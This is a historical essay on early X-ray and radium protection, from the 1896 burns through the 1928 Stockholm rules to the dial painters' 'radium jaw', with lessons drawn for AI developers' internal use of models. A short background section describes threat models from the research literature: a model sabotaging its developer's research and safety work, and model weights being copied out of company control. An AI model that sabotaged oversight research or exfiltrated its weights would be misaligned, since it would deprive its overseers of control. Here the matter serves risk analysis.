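# How safety rules for radiation formed before its harms were understood, and what this suggests for the internal use of AI models

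## Background: radiation, exposure and the internal use of AI models

Radiation protection consists of the rules, limits and working habits that protect people from the harmful effects of X-rays and radioactive materials. It began soon after the German physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895. In 1896, Wolfram Fuchs of Chicago was already advising X-ray users to keep exposures short. X-ray workers had safety rules for nearly four decades before the first international limit on how much radiation they could receive was set in 1934.

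They also didn't know how large the harm was. According to the epidemiologist Richard Doll's *Hazards of ionising radiation* (1995), the first attempts to quantify the risks in humans came half a century after Röntgen's discovery. Until then, doctors had learned of the dangers from animal experiments or by noticing that certain injuries went with certain work. Yet the work seems to have become safer long before that. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) estimated that people who took up medical X-ray work in 1896 ran a risk of up to 10 to 25 per cent of eventually dying from radiation, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for those who started in the first years of the twentieth century. This fall came before any international limit existed. Better equipment and changed habits may each explain some of it.

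Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their newest models internally, often weeks or months before release, while they are still finding out what the models can do. The history of radiation may help these companies if it shows what leads people to adopt protective rules before they know the harm. It may also mislead them, since a computer program differs from radiation in most of the ways that matter for safety.

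### X-rays and radium

An X-ray tube is an airless glass vessel in which a beam of electrons strikes a metal target. The collision produces X-rays, which are waves like light but with far more energy, enough to pass through flesh. Röntgen had covered the tube in black card, so what came out of it could not be ordinary light. The first paper on the rays, which Smithsonian Magazine dates to December 1895, included an image of the bones in his wife's hand, with her wedding ring visible. According to the medical physicist Jim Malone, over 1,100 papers on X-rays appeared the following year.

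Radioactivity is the spontaneous breakdown of unstable atoms, which release energy as they change. The French scientist Henri Becquerel discovered it by accident in 1896. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), he put photographic plates away in a drawer with fragments of a uranium mineral and later found that radiation had marked them. Marie Skłodowska-Curie named the phenomenon, and in 1898 she and her husband Pierre Curie identified two new radioactive elements, polonium and radium.

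An X-ray tube has a switch, but radium gives off radiation all the time, which is the main difference for a person handling them. *Radionuclide Basics*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the half-life of radium's most stable common form as 1,600 years, meaning that half of any quantity remains after that time. Doctors used radium in treatments, and manufacturers mixed it into luminous paint for watch and instrument dials.

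X-rays and the radiation from radium are called ionizing because they carry enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. This can break the DNA in a living cell. The cell may then die, repair itself, or survive with an error in its DNA.

### Outside the body and inside it

A worker standing near an X-ray tube receives external exposure, which ends when somebody shields the source or the worker walks away, as the World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *Ionizing radiation and health effects* (2023). Internal exposure begins when a radioactive substance enters the body through the mouth, the lungs or a wound. Moving away from the source does not stop this exposure, which continues until the body gets rid of the substance.

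Radium is particularly harmful when swallowed. According to the EPA, about 80 per cent of swallowed radium promptly leaves the body, while the other 20 per cent enters the blood, and part of that stays in the bones for life. Radium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body deposits it in the skeleton. Specialists use the term body burden for the amount of a radioactive substance in a person's body at a given time.

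Much of radium's radiation consists of alpha particles, heavy fragments of atoms that a sheet of paper can stop. Skin blocks them fairly well, but radium inside the skeleton exposes living cells to them directly. The US National Research Council's *Health Risks of Radon and Other Internally Deposited Alpha-Emitters* (1988) treated alpha particles as the root cause of the damage, and placed the cells that give rise to radium's bone cancers less than a tenth of a millimetre from the bone surface. Distance and shielding work well against an X-ray tube but are of little use to a person who already carries radium, so the useful rule is the one that keeps radium out of the mouth.

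### Early and late harm

Some radiation injuries are easier to trace to their cause than others. A threshold effect is an injury that appears only above a certain dose and gets worse as the dose increases. A skin burn is the plainest example, and Becquerel suffered skin damage from a vial of radium he carried in his pocket. Such an injury occurs when radiation kills or damages so many cells in one place that the tissue fails. It appears early and at the site of exposure, so the victim has a reasonable chance of guessing the cause.

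A stochastic effect is a harm, such as cancer, whose probability depends on the dose but whose severity does not. A larger dose makes leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming tissue, more likely, but a person who develops it after a small dose is no less ill. Most exposed people never develop it. Doctors cannot tell whether radiation caused a particular cancer because, as UNEP points out, no type of cancer is caused only by radiation. About four people in ten develop some cancer in any case. The extra cases show up only when researchers compare large groups. The most comprehensive comparison, of some 86,500 survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had by 2016 found a few hundred more cancers than expected.

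Latency, the time between an exposure and the appearance of the harm, makes the connection even harder to see. For leukaemia it can be a few years; for most other cancers it is at least ten years and often several decades. Among women who had worked with luminous radium paint, bone cancers appeared on average 27 years after first exposure, and the longest interval in any radium case was 63 years. The shortest interval the National Research Council reported for heavily exposed people was seven years, so a dial painter would have seen no bone cancer among her colleagues in her first five years on the job.

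The bone cancers caused by radium were relatively easy to detect because bone cancer is so rare. Of 2,403 people whose radium dose researchers had estimated, 64 had developed it, when fewer than two cases would normally be expected. The same number of extra cases of a common cancer would have been much harder to detect.

At low doses, any extra cancer risk is too small to measure. Regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely free of risk. EPA cites laboratory data and studies of exposed people in support of the model, but the evidence is mixed. A straight line through the radium data predicts more bone cancers at low doses than occurred, and the National Research Council thought that science could not really settle whether cancer has a threshold dose. If every dose carries some risk, as the model assumes,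 employers should not only stay under a limit but also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, a principle known as ALARA.

### Rules, limits and norms

A handling rule is an instruction about how to work with a hazard that states no permitted amount of exposure, such as "Wear ear defenders near the saw" in a workshop with a loud circular saw. An exposure limit is a number that a worker's exposure may not exceed, such as an average of 85 decibels over an eight-hour day. Either one is also a hazard-handling norm if people in the field expect each other to follow it, whether or not the law requires it. The ear-defender rule is a norm if people in the workshop expect each other to wear them and would correct a newcomer who didn't. The noise limit is a norm if they check the meter and expect their colleagues to do so. A rule on a poster that everybody ignores is still a handling rule, but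 it is not a norm.

The distinction partly explains why rules came before numerical limits. To require ear defenders, a foreman needs only a suspicion that the saw damages hearing and a cheap way to keep the noise out. To set a noise limit, he needs a unit, an instrument, and a belief about how much noise a person can bear. X-ray users in 1896 had no reliable version of any of these. The distinction does not explain why anyone followed the rules, or why rules for some hazards came much later than for others.

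When numbers did arrive, they rested on the idea of a tolerance dose, the exposure that experts of the 1920s and 1930s believed a healthy worker could bear without injury. The units changed along the way:

| Unit | What it measures | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| Erythema dose | The amount of X-rays that just reddens the skin; a stand-in from before reliable measurement | Very roughly 600 roentgens, or 6,000 millisieverts to the skin; it varied with the tube and the person |
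| Roentgen (R) | Exposure to X-rays, from the electric charge they produce in air; adopted in 1928 | About 10 millisieverts, if X-rays reach the whole body |
| Millisievert (mSv) | Dose weighted for biological effect; the modern unit | About 0.1 for a chest X-ray, 3 for an average person's yearly dose, 10 for an abdominal CT scan |
| Microcurie (µCi) | The activity of a radioactive substance, and so the unit for a radium body burden | The activity of one millionth of a gram of radium, or 37,000 atoms breaking down per second |

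Conversions between the older units and the millisievert are approximate. A dose that reddens a patch of skin on the hand would probably kill an untreated person if the whole body received it, so comparisons of limits have to account for how much of the body each limit covers.

### AI models before release

The AI models discussed here are programs trained on very large amounts of data to produce text, computer code and plans. Chatbots and agents both run on these models. Agents use other software to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each one. A developer can copy a model by copying its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces.

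Internal use means a developer's own use of a model for research, coding, testing or other work, often before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) used the term "internal deployment" only for systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also included in-house versions of public models when those versions have greater abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The broader definition is more useful because a public model can pose different hazards when its developer runs it without the filters.

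Companies can use an AI model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before the public launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. The company then gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. This is an example of a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm if somebody misuses it or the model uses it without permission. Another example is the ability to help make biological or chemical weapons.

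A model with such an ability already has it when staff begin to use it. Release changes who can use the model and which safeguards apply. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with whatever the user asks. They have sound reasons to do so. Delaney and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to measure how far it helped people with a virology protocol, and a model that refused to answer would have made a poor test. Still, an employee with access to that version has a more dangerous tool than any customer.

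Internal models may also have wider access to a company's systems. An agent that helps with AI research needs the company's code and computing power, and may have access to the weights of other models or to the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues argued that commercial pressure favours broad access and light safeguards, since safeguards often reduce what a model can do and there are no customers to complain. In 2025 they were largely inferring this from incentives, and they acknowledged that there was no public evidence about what internal systems were allowed to access. A year later, Delaney and colleagues had more documentation. They distinguished harm that a model causes on its own initiative from harm by an employee who misuses or steals it. The worst outcomes they listed are sabotage of the company's research (including its safety research), weapons development or large cyberattacks,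 and an unauthorised copy of the weights outside the company's control.

Outsiders see little of how a company uses its AI models internally, and the company itself may learn what a model can do mainly by using it. Incidents during developers' own testing in 2026 illustrated the problem. Delaney and colleagues want developers to argue in writing that a model is safe to use internally whenever it is substantially more capable or riskier than earlier models. The fullest form of such a document is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular activity is acceptably safe.

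## How X-ray workers moved from injuries to handling rules, 1896 to 1928

### The first injuries and the first advice

Injuries began within weeks of Röntgen's announcement. Early in 1896 two schoolteachers in Gothenburg built an X-ray tube and each X-rayed a finger. About a week later both had burns, according to *Pandora's Box* (2019) by the Swedish radiation-protection physicist Bo Lindell. In March Thomas Edison reported that long experiments had left his eyes sore and red.

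The most detailed early account came in July from G. M. Frey of Boston, whose letter to the *Electrical Engineer* appears in the International Day of Radiology's *Story of Radiology* (2013). Frey had exposed his hand for ten or fifteen minutes a day. He noticed nothing for about a week, but then the skin turned brown, and the hand swelled, went blue and blistered. It began to improve three or four days after he stopped. He then used the same hand, without thinking, to test three tubes. This exposed it for a minute and a half at most, but the healing stopped for several days.

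That summer a Berlin doctor saw a 17-year-old whom experimenters had exposed to X-rays almost daily for four weeks, usually for five or ten minutes at a time. The teenager had a nearly bald patch at the temples, and a plate-sized area of skin on his back had come loose. Neither he nor the experimenters had noticed anything wrong during the sessions.

Early X-ray equipment gave very large doses because it took so long to form an image. Gerrit Kemerink, whose estimates of early workers' risk appear above, later X-rayed a hand specimen with a machine from the 1890s. *The First X-ray, 1895*, in The Scientist, reports that the image took 90 minutes and that the hand received about 1,500 times the dose it would today.

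Wolfram Fuchs, an electrical engineer who ran an X-ray laboratory in Chicago, had carried out more than 1,400 examinations by the end of 1896. In December he published three pieces of advice in the *Western Electrician*:

- Make the exposure as short as possible.
- Keep the tube at least 12 inches (30 cm) from the body.
- Rub Vaseline into the skin and leave a layer on the part to be exposed.

All three are handling rules, and two of them work. Halving the time halves the exposure. Doubling the distance reduces it further, because the rays spread out as they travel and their intensity falls with the square of the distance. A hand 12 inches from the tube receives about a quarter of what it would at 6 inches. The Vaseline was useless because a thin layer of grease stops almost none of the rays.

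Fuchs, who gave the earliest well-known X-ray safety advice, badly underestimated the hazard. He wrote that an X-ray burn was no more dangerous than an ordinary one, and that lost hair grew back. Surgeons later amputated his fingers and thumbs one after another. He gave up his laboratory in 1905 and died of cancer in 1907. Most of his advice was still sound, because shorter exposures and more distance reduce the harm from nearly anything a machine gives off, even when nobody knows what it is.

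### Why many people blamed something else

Many users accepted that people were getting hurt but doubted that X-rays were the cause. In *Radiation*, a history of early warnings about the hazard, Lambert writes that some offered other explanations, such as static electricity or individual sensitivity, and some denied that X-rays had any effect on the body. He adds that people assumed they could not be harmed by something they could not see or feel.

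Static electricity was a plausible cause because X-ray tubes ran on very high voltages, and anyone close enough to receive a large dose of rays was also close to the electrical supply. In December 1896, Frey published a second note titled "X-rays harmless with the static machine", referring to one of the devices that powered the tubes. He seems to have concluded that the harm depended on the power source. Three experimenters with sore eyes, Edison, William Morton and Nikola Tesla, suspected eye strain.

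The idea that some people were more sensitive to X-rays than others was harder to refute. Some operators developed burns while others who seemed to do the same work did not. An uninjured operator might have had tougher skin or a smaller dose, but nobody could measure the dose, and tubes differed greatly in their output. Burns also took a week or more to appear, which made their cause harder to identify because by then the victim had usually done many other things that could irritate the skin.

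Prominent physicians often denied the danger in a milder way, claiming that X-rays were harmless and that misuse caused the injuries. They were wrong about the rays, but their view was compatible with safety rules, since a doctor who believed that only careless operators got burned had a reason to tell operators to be careful.

### The evidence that changed minds

In late 1896, the American physicist and electrical engineer Elihu Thomson tested on himself whether X-rays caused injuries. He held the little finger of his left hand near an X-ray tube for half an hour a day over several days. The finger became painful, stiff, red, swollen and blistered. Because the damage appeared on the finger he had chosen beforehand, coincidence was no longer a plausible explanation. Thomson also reported that the damage increased with exposure. The experiment was weaker evidence against other explanations,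 because Thomson could have been unusually sensitive and his finger was close to high-voltage equipment. It convinced only some of his contemporaries.

Thomson then compared tubes and found that the burns came mainly from "soft" rays, which the skin absorbs easily, while "hard" rays mostly pass through. He advised operators to use hard tubes, reasoning that rays the skin did not absorb could not injure it. This was good advice for preventing burns, but hard rays deposit some of their energy deeper in the body, where they can damage the blood-forming tissue. An experiment on a finger would not have revealed that damage.

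In a 1901 paper titled "X-light kills", William Rollins, a Boston dentist who had been injured by X-rays, showed that they could do more than burn. He exposed guinea pigs for two hours a day, and they died between the eighth and eleventh days, after about 16 to 22 hours of exposure. A pregnant animal lost her foetus. The animals died within a few days of each other, so individual sensitivity is a poor explanation for their deaths. The experiment did not show what a much smaller daily exposure would do to a person over ten years, which X-ray operators needed to know.

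Rollins nevertheless told doctors to wear protective glasses, to enclose the tube in a box that let out only the beam they needed, and to cover the rest of the patient. He also proposed testing the box by placing a photographic plate outside it. If the plate had not fogged after seven minutes, the shielding was good enough. Lambert counts this as the first suggestion of a tolerance dose, though the test checked the box's shielding and set no limit on the operator's total exposure. Even if the box passed every morning, his exposure over a year would depend on how long he worked.

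The evidence of cancer came from individual patients. In 1902 a Hamburg doctor named Frieben described a skin cancer on the hand of a man who worked with X-ray tubes. Clarence Dally, Edison's glass-blower and assistant, died in 1904. He had worked on the fluoroscope, a device that showed a moving X-ray image on a glowing screen. Dally had lost his hair, his hands were severely damaged, and surgeons had amputated an arm. Edison had already abandoned the fluoroscope after seeing the injuries.

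These cases showed that the damage could kill years after the first exposure, but they were weak evidence of how often it would. A single skin cancer could have had another cause, though that was less likely when it appeared on an X-ray worker's hand, and Dally's exposure had been extreme. An operator with healthy hands could look at Dally's case and reasonably conclude that he was being careful enough.

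According to the International Day of Radiology history, it was generally accepted by about 1900 that heavy exposure to X-rays burned the skin. The cancer case and Dally's death came later and made the hazard look much more serious, as did the Hamburg radiologist Heinrich Albers-Schönberg's discovery in 1903 that X-rays could make animals sterile. German operators soon began dressing from head to toe in protective clothing.

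### Why practice lagged behind advice

Even so, operators kept putting their own hands in the beam. Early tubes contained a little gas, and the rays' penetrating power changed with the gas pressure, so operators had to check a tube before using it. They usually did this by holding a hand between the tube and the fluoroscope, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Moments in radiology history* describes. A hand was a convenient test object because it contained both bone and flesh, was free, and was always available. The unshielded tube sent rays in all directions, so the operator's face and body received some too.

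In 1896, Frey described what a minute and a half of the hand test did to his hand. Albers-Schönberg, who died of radiation injuries in 1921, warned against the test in safety rules he published in 1903. British guidance did not prohibit it until 1915.

Each test was brief, and the operator felt nothing. The Birmingham radiologist John Hall-Edwards had a skin inflammation for about six years before he noticed that three fingers of his left hand were losing strength. The fingers became useless, and surgeons finally amputated because of a painful cancerous ulcer. No single exposure in those six years did noticeable harm, so an operator who waited for a clear warning before stopping would get it too late.

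The hazard also drew attention long before there were agreed rules. The Roentgen Society, a British association of X-ray users, set up a committee on X-ray injuries in 1898, according to the Nuclear Museum. Rollins published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904, but Lambert found that doctors often ignored them. Gloves and aprons became routine in Britain after 1905. Even so, George Kaye, a physicist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, remembered many departments where a person could hold up a portable screen almost anywhere and see the bones of the hand. Some medical X-ray units still had practically no protection in the 1940s.

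A law did not necessarily help. Denmark began requiring a licence for X-ray work in 1907, apparently the first country to do so, but Lindell says few people seem to have complied. Protective measures were norms for handling the hazard in some hospitals and only advice in others, and nobody was checking which applied where.

The First World War made this worse, because armies needed X-ray images of thousands of fractures and embedded bullets, so they recruited untrained operators and gave them crude equipment. In 1913, the American physicist William Coolidge had introduced a much more powerful type of tube. The International Day of Radiology history lists it among the reasons that more protection became necessary, while Lambert credits it with greatly reducing doses, because exposures that had taken an hour could now be short. Both accounts are plausible, since a stronger beam is safer for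 a patient who needs less time in it but more dangerous for an operator who stands beside an unshielded tube all day.

### Professional bodies take over

According to the Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996), radiation workers relied for several decades mainly on professional guidelines, not governments, for protection. In 1913 the German Roentgen Society issued an information sheet that cited deaths among radiologists. It specified the thickness of lead for protective screens and told operators to keep their distance even behind a screen. It also said that any assistant, nurse or student could refuse to take part in X-ray work if the protection was inadequate, and that employers must never dismiss anyone for refusing. Lindell thought the recommendations, if followed, would have completely prevented radiation injuries among staff.

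In Britain, the physicist Sidney Russ was worried about the wartime recruits. The Roentgen Society discussed the matter on 1 June 1915 and called for "the universal adoption of stringent rules". That year's guidance required enclosed tubes and prohibited testing them with the hand. It also required a qualified medical practitioner with experience of X-ray work. Meinhold's *The Evolution of Radiation Protection* connects this last requirement with concern about electrotherapists and other "unqualified" practitioners. Doctors therefore had two reasons to support the rules, which protected operators and kept out competitors. The War Office issued instructions for military X-ray staff, but the initiative seems to have faded during the war.

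A series of deaths revived it. In March 1921 the well-known British radiologist Ironside Bruce died, and newspapers questioned whether X-ray tubes were adequately shielded. The Roentgen Society first complained about the press's scientific competence and taste for lurid writing, but on 29 March its chairman, Robert Knox, wrote to *The Times* to propose a committee of inquiry. The British X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, under the physician Humphry Rolleston, produced a preliminary report in July and a second memorandum in December. Rolleston paid much of the cost himself.

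The July report said that efficient protection and suitable working conditions could prevent the dangers of over-exposure. The harms it named were visible injury to the skin and other surface tissues, and damage to the internal organs and blood. It recommended a maximum of seven working hours a day, Sundays and two half-days off each week, and a month's holiday a year. It also gave detailed instructions on shielding but set no exposure limit.

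The national code came only about four months after a letter in a newspaper, while the resolution of 1915 had led to little in almost six years. The committee could work fast because the technical content was mostly old. Shielding, distance and short exposures had all been in print for twenty years. Several other countries followed over the next few years, including Italy and the Soviet Union in 1925.

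That same year radiologists held their first international congress, in London. They were more concerned with measurement than protection, because doctors in different countries had no common way to state how much radiation they were giving a patient. The congress set up a committee on units and agreed to prepare for one on protection at the next congress, in Stockholm.

Kaye's job was to find physicists who might take an interest. In 1927 he visited the National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory, and found Lauriston Taylor, who was 25 and had just arrived on a one-year contract. *Lauriston Taylor* (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025) describes how Taylor had expected to study X-ray spectra. His supervisor left within a week, the head of the section left about two weeks later, and Taylor had to build a programme for measuring radiation doses in a poorly equipped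 laboratory. He stayed for 37 years. The field was so small that a newcomer with a year's experience could represent the United States.

### The Stockholm recommendations of 1928

The Stockholm congress brought together 964 participants from 46 countries in July 1928. Taylor recalled half a century later that he had worked out the protection proposals with Kaye, the British doctor Stanley Melville, and Gustav Grossmann, a physicist at the German manufacturer Siemens. The four held one session in a corner of Stockholm City Hall during the opening reception. Grossmann was being difficult, and Kaye guessed that he was uneasy about leaving his wife alone. Taylor asked her to dance, and the discussion went better after that.

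The four could start from a fairly complete set of proposals that the British had submitted, based on their rules of 1921. The Swedish proposals followed the British ones closely. Taylor said the recommendations that circulated in the United States were identical to the British ones except for the last paragraph or two. Because the experts had largely copied the same document, the international agreement of 1928 is weaker evidence than it looks that they had reached the same conclusions independently.

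The congress approved a permanent body, the International X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee, which became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) in 1950. At least four of its seven members were physicists. The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert was chairman, largely as a courtesy to the host country. Kaye and Melville were the secretaries, and ICRP's *Key Figures* calls Kaye a driving force in the committee's formation and early years. The chairman held office only during the congress, so any continuity came from the secretaries.

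The recommendations filled 41 short paragraphs, which Lindell describes in detail:

| Subject | Paragraphs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1 | Heads of departments have a duty to provide protection and suitable working conditions |
| Working hours | 1 | At most seven hours a day and five days a week; at least a month's holiday |
| Rooms | 7 | Above ground, with windows and ten changes of air an hour |
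| X-ray work | 13 | An extra screen equal to 1 mm of lead for operators doing diagnostic work |
| High voltage | 5 | Insulating floors; overhead leads at least 3 metres up |
| Radium and radon | 14 | Long tongs, preferably wooden; 5 cm of lead around each 100 mg in storage |

The holidays were exceptional for the 1920s, when even a five-day week was new to most people. They were meant to reduce exposure by keeping staff away from work. Experts also feared that damage to the blood would leave staff vulnerable to infection, and hoped that fresh air and rest would counteract this. The rules on windows and ventilation came from the same belief. Like Fuchs's twelve inches, the holidays were useful even where the reasoning behind them was doubtful, because they did reduce exposure.

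To check the shielding for leaks, someone placed a fluorescent screen where the operator normally stood, let his eyes adapt to the dark, and looked for a glow. The shielding passed if he saw no appreciable light. The method was cheap, any hospital could use it, and it did not require a unit for measuring radiation. But it was only as sensitive as the screen and the eye, so it missed radiation that was too weak to produce a visible glow but could still add up over a working life.

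In its recommendations on radium, the committee advised departments to give simple tasks to temporary staff, who would do them for no more than six months. This shows that the committee was trying to prevent injuries that occur only above a threshold dose. The rule works very well against such injuries, since staff leave before their doses add up to one. It is much less helpful against cancer because, under the linear no-threshold model, dividing the same total dose among more people leaves the expected number of cases unchanged.

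None of the 41 paragraphs stated how much radiation a worker could receive. The congress had only just adopted the roentgen, and although a few physicists had already proposed tolerance doses, the committee did not use them. A later estimate puts the dose to medical staff at the time at about 1,000 millisieverts a year, fifty times the present international limit of 20. This roughly matches observations from the mid-1920s, when physicians and technicians in shielded areas received about a hundredth of a skin-reddening dose each month, which the International Day of Radiology history converts to 700 millisieverts a year. Handling rules had probably ended most of the severe burns in departments that followed them, but exposure was still far above what regulators would now accept.

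### A committee without powers

The committee could only make recommendations, which governments were free to ignore. Lambert notes that Britain had no legal regulations on radiation safety until 1961. The committee hardly existed between congresses, which took place about every three years. In Paris in 1931 its members made only small changes, apart from recommending that X-ray and radium workers have medical and blood examinations at least twice a year. The committee set the first international exposure limit at a one-day meeting in Zürich on 26 July 1934.

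Kaye tried to make up for this by asking the members to organise protection work in their own countries. Taylor did so in the United States, where three committees drawn from the same nine or ten people had sometimes produced three different sets of recommendations. The new Advisory Committee on X-Ray and Radium Protection held its first official meeting in New York on 18 September 1929. Each radiological society nominated a radiologist and a physicist, according to Meinhold, and X-ray equipment manufacturers chose two members. William Coolidge, whose tube had changed the field, represented the manufacturers and was the first chairman, but Taylor soon replaced him in that role.

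It was never quite clear whom this committee advised, and Taylor came to think it better not to say. The Bureau of Standards paid for much of the work and printed the reports as its own handbooks, yet the committee insisted that it did not answer to the government. The handbooks had no official force, but the arrangement allowed the committee to publish its first recommendations in the spring of 1931, less than two years after it first met. It also gave the companies that sold X-ray machines a say in how safe the machines had to be.

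The international protection committee ran into trouble over its membership. It had stayed small on purpose after seeing the committee on units let each country send two people. Forty attended the units meeting in Paris in 1931, and by Taylor's count six or eight of them knew the subject. But in Zürich the Swiss hosts applied the same two-person rule to the protection committee and also appointed two honorary chairmen, so four of the eleven people present were Swiss. René Ledoux-Lebard of France arrived believing he was still chairman from the previous meeting.

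There was a more serious problem with the German seat. The German government had replaced Grossmann with Hermann Behnken, a physicist from the national standards laboratory. Behnken told Taylor that Grossmann had been replaced because he was Jewish.

The members responded with written rules under which the committee itself would choose which countries and national laboratories to invite, and each would have one representative. Lindell, who later chaired the ICRP, thought this was the origin of the organisation's independence in appointing its members, and that it had made the organisation efficient but had also attracted criticism. The list of future members agreed in Zürich included one Swiss instead of four, but it still included Behnken.

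A body that selects its own members is as hard for outsiders to correct as it is for a government to capture. From the late 1960s, critics accused both the ICRP and its American counterpart of favouring the nuclear industry, and pointed out that the same experts sat on several supposedly independent committees. Taylor had served on more of these committees than almost anyone. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi report that he usually replied by appealing to the scientists' integrity. This did little to answer the complaint, because overlapping roles can influence the judgement of honest people too.

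## How the harm to radium dial painters was recognised, 1917 to 1931

### The work and the brush

The young women who painted luminous watch dials were swallowing radium, so the distance and lead screens that protected X-ray operators could not have saved them.

Luminous paint consisted mainly of zinc sulphide, a powder that gives off a flash of light when an alpha particle hits it. A trace of radium kept it glowing. Sabin von Sochocky, a doctor who had emigrated from Europe to the United States, developed a radium paint around 1913. The First World War then created a large market for watches and aircraft instruments that people could read in the dark. Sharpe, in *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters*, gives the industry's output as 8,500 dials in 1913 and 2.2 million in 1919.

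The largest factory was in Orange, New Jersey. It belonged to a company that von Sochocky had co-founded, which became the US Radium Corporation in 1921. Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, reports that it employed up to 250 dial painters at its peak, some only 15 years old. The company usually paid $1.44 for every 24 dials, so a quick painter could earn a good income. Former workers remembered the job as light and pleasant.

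The numerals were tiny, so the painters needed a fine point on the brush. The physicist Robley Evans, who studied them for decades, explained that they found a cloth or their fingers too harsh for shaping it, so they used their lips and swallowed the paint that came off. *Radium Girls*, published by the American university consortium ORAU, reports that some plants trained new workers to point brushes with their lips, and that instructors sometimes swallowed paint to show that it was harmless. The New Jersey paint was water-based and needed a brush, but most radium paint made elsewhere had an oil or varnish base, and workers applied it with glass rods or metal pen nibs.

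In 1925, two people tried to estimate how much paint a worker swallowed. Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, assumed she painted 250 dials a day and licked the brush 14 times for each. Frederick Flinn, an industrial hygienist at Columbia University whom US Radium had hired, visited a factory where the painters drew their brushes through a cloth instead. He collected the cloths for a week and worked out how much paint would have ended up in the painters' mouths if they had licked the brushes.

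The amount of radium in that paint is less certain. Argonne National Laboratory's history of the radium cases gives two figures for the paint's strength, one from the federal investigator Swen Kjaer and the other from Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner.

| Basis of the estimate | Paint swallowed per day | Radium swallowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman's count of dials and licks | 1.75 g | About 2.5 to 21 µCi, if his weekly figures cover six working days |
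| Flinn's cloths, with Kjaer's figure for the paint | 0.5 g | 2.5 µCi |
| Flinn's cloths, with Martland's figure for the paint | 0.5 g | 13 to 17 µCi |

The highest estimate is about eight times the lowest. Over 300 working days, the estimates total between 750 and roughly 6,000 µCi, close to ORAU's range of a few hundred to a few thousand a year. Even on the lowest estimate, about 0.5 µCi entered a painter's blood each day. That is five times the amount the 1941 American limit would allow in a worker's body, although the body gets rid of most absorbed radium within weeks.

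From about mid-1919 the company also used mesothorium, a cheaper form of radium that came from the waste of making gas mantles. In *Prevalence of Technical Mesothorium in Self-Luminous Compounds*, Keane, Holtzman and Rundo analysed old samples of the company's paint. In most samples where they could measure both forms, mesothorium had supplied seven to ten times as much radioactivity as ordinary radium.

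### Why swallowing radium seemed safe

Doctors were giving radium to patients at the time. Frederick Proescher, who ran a radium producer's research laboratory, injected 34 people and reported that they tolerated doses of up to 1,000 µCi well. He estimated the lethal dose at 60,000 µCi. The American Medical Association approved radium products for internal use in 1914 and did not withdraw its approval until 1932. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised US Radium, had swallowed radium himself to see how quickly it left his body. This experience with radium made the small amount of paint on dial painters' lips seem trivial, but it could not reveal a disease that takes years to appear.

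People who handled concentrated radium were much more careful. At the National Bureau of Standards, which checked most of the radium sold in the United States, the physicist Ernest Dorsey had burned his hands over six and a half years of work. His staff used forceps and lead screens, and the Bureau tested their blood regularly. In January 1922 the US Public Health Service began an 18-month study of the staff. Its investigators placed dental X-ray film on the workers' bodies, found that the forehead was receiving a rather large dose, and introduced measures to reduce it. They also recommended fans to remove radon, the radioactive gas that radium produces.

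During those same months, dial painters were licking brushes coated with radium paint. The investigators suspected that radiation damaged the bone marrow, but they did not realise that swallowed radium would behave like calcium and settle in the bones. Scientists had learned that radium was dangerous from the burns it caused, and the small amounts in the paint did not burn the painters' lips.

### From phosphorus to "radium jaw"

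In October 1922 a doctor in Orange reported a dial painter with necrosis of the jaw, the death of part of the bone. She had painted dials for two and a half years and had seemed healthy when she left the job, two and a half years before the report. The doctor diagnosed phosphorus poisoning, which was known to destroy match workers' jaws. New Jersey law provided compensation for that disease, so local and state health officials inspected the plants. They found no phosphorus and therefore recorded no violation.

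On 30 January 1923 Martin Szamatolski, a chemist working for the state, wrote that he believed radium had instead caused the jaw condition. He repeated this in April, after samples of the paint had gone for analysis. Sharpe calls his opinion unsupported but accurate. Szamatolski could rule out phosphorus and knew that the paint contained radium, but he had no evidence that radium could cause the condition.

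Seven dial painters died between 1922 and 1924. The causes listed on their death certificates included mouth ulcers, syphilis, anaemia, blood poisoning and phosphorus. Nobody performed autopsies, partly because state health officials had looked for the wrong poison, failed to find it, and passed the plants as safe.

Local dentists were treating many young women for what they called "jaw rot". It healed so badly that some dentists refused to pull a dial painter's teeth, for fear of causing it. In September 1924 the dentist Theodor Blum published an account of one patient and mentioned "radium jaw" in a footnote. He had never seen a similar case and was unsure of the cause.

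### The Harvard report

By then US Radium already had a report that pointed to radium. Its president, Arthur Roeder, had called in three Harvard specialists in industrial health, Cecil Drinker, Katherine Drinker and William Castle, to ask about zinc. They visited the Orange plant on 16–18 April 1924. According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013), they found radium-contaminated dust throughout the factory and no precautions against it. Cecil Drinker noticed that the painters and even their corsets glowed. Sharpe thinks the glow may have come from zinc sulphide, which shines briefly after being in sunlight, even without radium.

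The three found that some of the workers were radioactive, which was better evidence than the glow. In June 1924 they reported to the company that radium was the likely cause, partly because they could find no other. They also advised the painters, on general principles, to stop putting brushes in their mouths. This handling rule made sense even if radium turned out to be harmless, because the painters had no good reason to swallow paint.

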